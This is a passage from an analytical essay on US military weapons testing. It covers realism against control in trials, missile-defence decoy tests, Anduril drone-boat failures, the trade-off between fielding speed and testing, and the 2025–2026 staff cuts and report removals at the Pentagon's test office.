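A test can look like combat and still omit the factors that drive performance. A trial of the XM16E1 in a muddy jungle with the old powder would have looked much more like Vietnam than one on an indoor range with the new powder, but only the indoor trial would have revealed the new powder's faster rate of fire.

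The Bradley armoured vehicle is a similar case. According to POGO, Air Force Colonel James Burton struggled for years to get the Army to fire live antitank weapons at a Bradley carrying its normal fuel and ammunition. A loaded Bradley looks the same from outside as an empty one, but fuel and ammunition can burn or explode after a hit. In 1986, Congress added live fire testing to DOT&E's duties.

For the example drone, the difference might look like this:

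| Feature of the test | Would a spectator notice? | Likely effect on the drone's results |
|---|---|---|
| Blank gunfire near the trucks | Yes | Small, unless smoke drifts into view |
| Enemy badges on the truck doors | Yes | Small, because the drone sees the trucks from above |
| Engines warm after a long drive | No | Large for the infrared camera |
| Forty tractors for every military truck | Perhaps | Large for precision |
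| Operator in the sixth hour of a shift | No | Possibly large |

No test can include every feature of combat, if only because nobody is trying to kill the operators. This is a better reason to choose features by their effect on the system's performance than to give up on realism, as some critics suggest. Testers who are unsure whether warm engines matter can fly the system past ten warm trucks and ten cold ones. If its performance differs greatly between the two groups, they should include engine heat in the main trial. A small difference in so few trucks wouldn't prove that heat is irrelevant.

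Testers can try only the features they think of, and few would have thought of the Marines' cardboard box. They therefore still need some flights against a red team.

### What ranges can't reproduce

Testers can reproduce many combat conditions, but not all. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E assessed the testing of 26 systems and rated it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Some of the shortfalls came from limits on ranges and instruments. Others came from problems that a programme can fix with time and money, such as a lack of operational tests before early fielding and test articles that differed from the fielded version.

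Safety and legal limits cause other gaps in realism. Jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones, so testers need permission to transmit and may have to use less power than an enemy would. A high-energy laser can damage eyes or aircraft well beyond its target. DOT&E reports that both American and enemy weapons now outrange the available airspace, and that cyber testers had to avoid some networks and subsystems.

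Testers have found ways around some of these limits. To test close-in missile defence, the Navy has traditionally used an unmanned ship, so that a missile that gets through does not endanger a crew. That ship is near the end of its life and needs a replacement. The Navy is also considering using submarines due for retirement as moving torpedo targets.

The test office calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible". Simulation can cover some of the conditions that live tests leave out, but it is hardest to validate for those that ranges can't reproduce. Tests can therefore reproduce some of the conditions that matter, such as engine heat, but not others, such as a full-power jamming attack on a city. Testers can at least report the conditions they can't reproduce as untested.

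### Realism against control

Realistic trials are also harder to control and repeat. Suppose testers want to know whether a new version of the drone's software detects vehicles at a rate 10 percentage points higher than the old one. Each flight passes ten vehicles, and the average detection rate is about 85%. In a scripted trial, where results vary only by chance, testers need about 20 flights with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. In free play, weather and enemy choices might add variation between flights with a standard deviation of 15 points, and testers would then need about 55 flights with each version.

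The 20 scripted flights produce clear results, but only for the scripted conditions. Scripted tests are therefore worth keeping for comparing versions, because their conditions are controlled, but that control does not justify dropping free play, which can reveal problems outside the script.

### Decoys, sunlight and warning in missile-defence tests

The longest American argument about realistic tests concerns the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, which is designed to destroy the warheads of long-range missiles in space. A rocket releases a "kill vehicle", which uses infrared and visible-light sensors to pick out the warhead and then collides with it. Because space has no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, balloons can travel beside a warhead, and an attacker could release many of them as decoys.

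In the first successful intercept, in October 1999, the target included a mock warhead and one large balloon. Critics argued that the balloon looked too different from the warhead to be a fair decoy, and that engineers had given the system descriptions of the objects in advance. Officials replied that this was a developmental test, meant to show that the kill vehicle could hit a target at all, and that later tests would use harder decoys. A test in March 2002 used three balloons.

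Critics also complained that the early intercepts took place in daylight, when the sun made the target easier to see and affected its temperature. A night test in December 2002 could not show whether darkness would affect an intercept, because the kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster.

Critics also said crews had too much warning. The crews knew roughly when the target would launch and where it would fly, and in several early tests a beacon on the mock warhead helped the system track it. Officials pointed out that the beacon was needed because the range had no suitable radar in the right place, and that surprise is difficult because testers have to clear ships and aircraft from a large area before such a launch.

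The three complaints concern different abilities:

| Missing condition | What a hit without it still shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys that resemble the warhead | The kill vehicle can steer into a fast object | Whether it can pick out the warhead |
| Darkness | The sensors work on a sunlit target | Whether they work on a target in the Earth's shadow |
| Surprise | The equipment works when everyone is ready | Whether crews detect and respond in time |

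Decoys probably matter most. If the kill vehicle can't distinguish a warhead from nine matching balloons and picks at random, it will pick the warhead one time in ten. The same kill vehicle could hit the target in every test that used a single, obviously different balloon.

The critics' position has its own difficulty, because someone can ask for a better decoy however many a test includes, and outsiders don't know what a particular enemy can build. DOT&E's latest annual assessment of the missile-defence system is classified, so the public can't check how realistic the newest decoys are. The office still supports building a detailed simulation of the whole defence, partly because safety and cost limit live tests, but funding for one such simulation ended in fiscal 2024.

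### Thirty drone boats

In a more recent trial, the two sides agreed that there was a failure but disagreed about what it meant. In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, autonomy software made by the American company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews towed them to shore until nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Four sailors accused Anduril of safety violations and of misguiding the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

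TechCrunch's summary of the same reporting, *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, puts the number of failed boats at "more than a dozen". The figure of 30 may be the number of boats in the launch, and the lower figure a cautious count of those that failed.

Anduril says that a software fault stopped several boats and that testing resumed after engineers fixed it. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that the company considers large events combining many systems the right place for such problems to appear. Anduril runs thousands of tests a year and admits that it fails a lot.

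The company is right that a failure in a trial is better than one in battle, but that doesn't show that finding the fault required a trial with 30 boats. If the boats idled together, a shared cause such as a wrong setting is more likely than 30 separate faults, which fits the sailors' reference to configuration. A rehearsal with two or three boats at a pier might have found it for much less money and risk. If the fault appeared only when many boats shared a network, the large trial was the right test. The public accounts don't give enough detail to decide which was the case.

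The sailors' safety complaint is a separate matter, because a trial can reveal a useful fault and still put people in danger. A July 2025 collision between two drone boats, which Reuters reported, is also separate, because it happened in a different test and involved boats from two other companies.

### Late fixes and slow deliveries

The test office says that shortfalls are significantly cheaper and easier to fix early in development. This is true of most hardware. If a drone needs a camera that costs $5,000 more, changing the design before production adds $5,000 to the cost of each drone. Making the change after 1,000 drones are in service also means recalling them all and discarding their old cameras. A software update can cost almost the same for 1,000 drones as for one, so the financial argument for early testing is weaker for AI than for hardware. The case for testing AI early rests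 more on the harm faulty software can do to its users before it is updated.

People who favour faster fielding answer that soldiers also die waiting for new systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Anduril likewise prefers "an 85 percent solution in the hands of our armed forces today" to a perfect one that comes too late.

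A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose the drone saves two lives a month if it works, but causes three deaths a month if it has a serious hidden fault, because patrols trust an empty screen. A test takes two months, while units in combat take four months to recognise the fault. Either way, repairs take another two months, during which nobody flies the drone.

- If the drone is sound, testing first costs four lives, because units wait two months for it.
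- If the drone is faulty, testing first saves 16 lives. It avoids 12 deaths before the units recognise the fault, and the repaired drone arrives two months sooner, which saves four more.

Testing first is better if the chance of a serious fault is above 20%, assuming the test always finds the fault. If it finds the fault only half the time, perhaps because it leaves out dust or low sun, the threshold rises to 40%. So delay is easier to justify when the test is realistic.

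The numbers are invented, and real programmes rarely know the chance of a fault. DOT&E rated 89 of 167 systems effective over the nine years before fiscal 2025, so serious shortfalls are common among the systems it evaluates. Many of those shortfalls would reduce performance without killing anyone, however, so the 47% of systems not rated effective shouldn't be used directly as the chance of a fault in the calculation.

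The value of an "85 percent solution" also depends on which 15 percent it misses. A drone that misses 15 percent of vehicles at random is useful almost everywhere, but if all the vehicles it misses are under trees, the enemy can hide there. Users need test results to know whether the misses are random or concentrated in certain conditions.

Testing may also speed up acceptance. Schmidt and Guertin argue that commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they don't know, and War on the Rocks makes the same point about AI models that arrive too quickly for anyone to map their failures. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by measurements of how fast units adopt tested and untested systems. War on the Rocks also reports that permission to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, so a two-month test that runs during that wait adds no delay.

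### Learning from combat

Another objection is that developers learn faster from combat than from any test range. Anduril told reporters that its Altius and Ghost drones struggled early in the war in Ukraine, where jamming left many drones with effective hit rates of 10 to 15%. Its engineers worked beside Ukrainian units and produced a redesigned aircraft, Ghost X, which the company says later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in American electronic-warfare tests.

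This is an advantage because no test range has a real enemy who changes methods every few weeks. But the lessons came from failures that the first users suffered. According to Chomsky, Ukraine received about 100 Altius systems in 2023. TechCrunch reports that Ukraine's security service found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, and that Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024. Anduril says that such problems are typical of weapons development and don't point to an underlying flaw.

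Combat also produces poor records. Suppose 30 of 100 drone flights meet heavy jamming and 25 of those 30 drones crash behind enemy lines, while all the others return. Of the 75 drones that return, only five, or 7%, met heavy jamming. An analyst using only their logs would think heavy jamming was rare. In a test, the testers know where the jammer was and can usually recover the wreck.

Combat reports and controlled tests work best together, because the reports can show which conditions matter and a test can then measure how much they matter and whether a repair works. The test office plans to use data from systems in operation. A country at peace has less evidence from combat, and lessons from Ukraine may not hold in the Arctic or at sea.

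### The January 2026 AI strategy

The argument over speed is now about American rules and staff. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including those on testing, and called for the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release.

Congress requires operational testing of major weapon programmes by law, so the board can't waive it. The AI-specific procedures in Manual 5000.101, such as the independent dataset and the tests against poisoning and evasion, are department policy, which the board could presumably waive. Much military AI also costs less than a major weapon programme, so the strategy could affect a headquarters staff aid far more than a new fighter.

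Thirty days is enough for some useful tests. A claim of 95% reliability requires 59 independent missions without a failure, which a team could complete in that time by running two a day. A claim of 99% would require ten a day. But a month is too short to wait for snow or to see how users' trust changes over a season. The strategy left the method of rapid adoption to later guidance.

War on the Rocks considers removing barriers necessary but insufficient, because the department lacks the people and equipment to evaluate what it adopts. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but did not name an office to carry it out.

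### Counting the cuts to the test office

DOT&E is an obvious candidate for that work, but it has shrunk. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to carry out its legal duties with 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also ended contractor support within seven days. He claimed the changes would save more than $300 million a year, and said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require.

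Published accounts disagree about the size of the cut, mostly because they count different things. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) includes a table of civilian posts by area. Its briefing slides, as quoted in the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, give a higher starting figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) give other figures.

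| Source | Before the order | After it | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's slides | 126 | 30 | Authorised civilian posts |
| GAO's table, added up | 89 | 30 in June 2025; 45 in January 2026 | Authorised civilian posts by area |
| Breaking Defense | 106 | 30 | Filled civilian posts before; authorised posts after |
| Military Times, May 2025 | 94 | About 45 | All staff, 82 of them civilians before the order |

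Descriptions of the cut as about half and as about three-quarters are both defensible, because the first compares all staff, including military personnel, and the second compares authorised civilian posts. GAO's table gives no reason why its areas add up to 89 rather than 126. The 45 posts in January 2026 are all civilian, so they represent a partial recovery rather than the 30 civilians and 15 military staff in Hegseth's order.

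Sources conflict on how many programmes were under oversight. GAO's table shows 265 in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, and the test office's annual report also gives 173 as of 30 September 2025. Breaking Defense reported 173 as the number before the removals, which conflicts with both primary documents.

POGO reported a drop from 251 to 152, but it counted only programmes marked for operational testing. The 173 also includes programmes marked for live fire testing alone. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reported such programmes on the list of 31 July 2025, and there were 21 of them if the list didn't change in the next two months. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) reported that 94 of the 251 programmes were removed, which would leave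 157, five more than POGO's count. The difference might come from entries that the office merged.

The drop doesn't measure lost scrutiny directly, because some programmes had finished testing, been cancelled or merged with others. The case of a chemical weapons detector is ambiguous. DOT&E removed it from oversight in July 2025 because its development had stabilised, but the programme hadn't finished retesting its upgrades. The Army's new XM7 rifle also lost its operational oversight, and POGO compares it with the M16 because both introduced a new cartridge. The comparison is a reason to test the rifle more, but not evidence that it will fail as the M16 did.

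### What the June report found

GAO concluded that the staff reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" that the office can provide. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The end of contractor support disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Some of the changes also streamlined the office's processes.

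The report's most quoted finding, which came from the action officers, is that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. The officers know the work better than anyone, but they also have an interest in the size of their office. Military Times noted that the finding doesn't identify any fielded system with an undetected problem. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, since a smaller office would find fewer of them.

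The test office's output is some evidence on the other side. In fiscal 2025 the office approved 87 test plans, published 43 reports, and rated about the same share of tests adequate as in earlier years. But the cuts came four months before the fiscal year ended, and teams had probably already planned or run many of those tests, so results for fiscal 2026 will be more informative.

As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the usual steps to deliver sooner. Action officers worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational tests. GAO made no formal recommendations in June, but asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these projects.

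An earlier GAO report, from December 2025, suggests a way to reduce the conflict between speed and testing. Its 13 recommendations include involving testers from the start of a programme and testing in repeated short cycles. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Warren's office, the Pentagon had addressed none of them by 12 August 2026.

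### The removal of public test reports

On 30 July 2026, the test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The removal became widely known in August. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered it and that the reports were moved to a network that requires a military access card. But POGO, which has put copies online, said that on 17 August the old files were still on the public site for anyone who knew their addresses.

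The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "vulnerability profiles" of American weapons, as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The concern is reasonable in principle, since harmless facts can together reveal a sensitive one. It better supports limiting the detail in new reports, but is a weak reason to hide old ones that others have already copied.

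The law limits what the Pentagon can withhold. If the annual report to Congress is classified or controlled, the director must submit a version that is neither, and POGO cites another statute that requires the department to post reports to Congress on a public website. POGO therefore thinks the removal appears to break the law. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had demanded an explanation. In their letter, they set a deadline of 26 August and asked the Pentagon to restore the reports.

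The annual reports describe test results and limitations, such as unrealistic conditions and unvalidated models. Without these reports, people outside government would find it much harder to tell whether a system passed a realistic test, an unrealistic one, or none.
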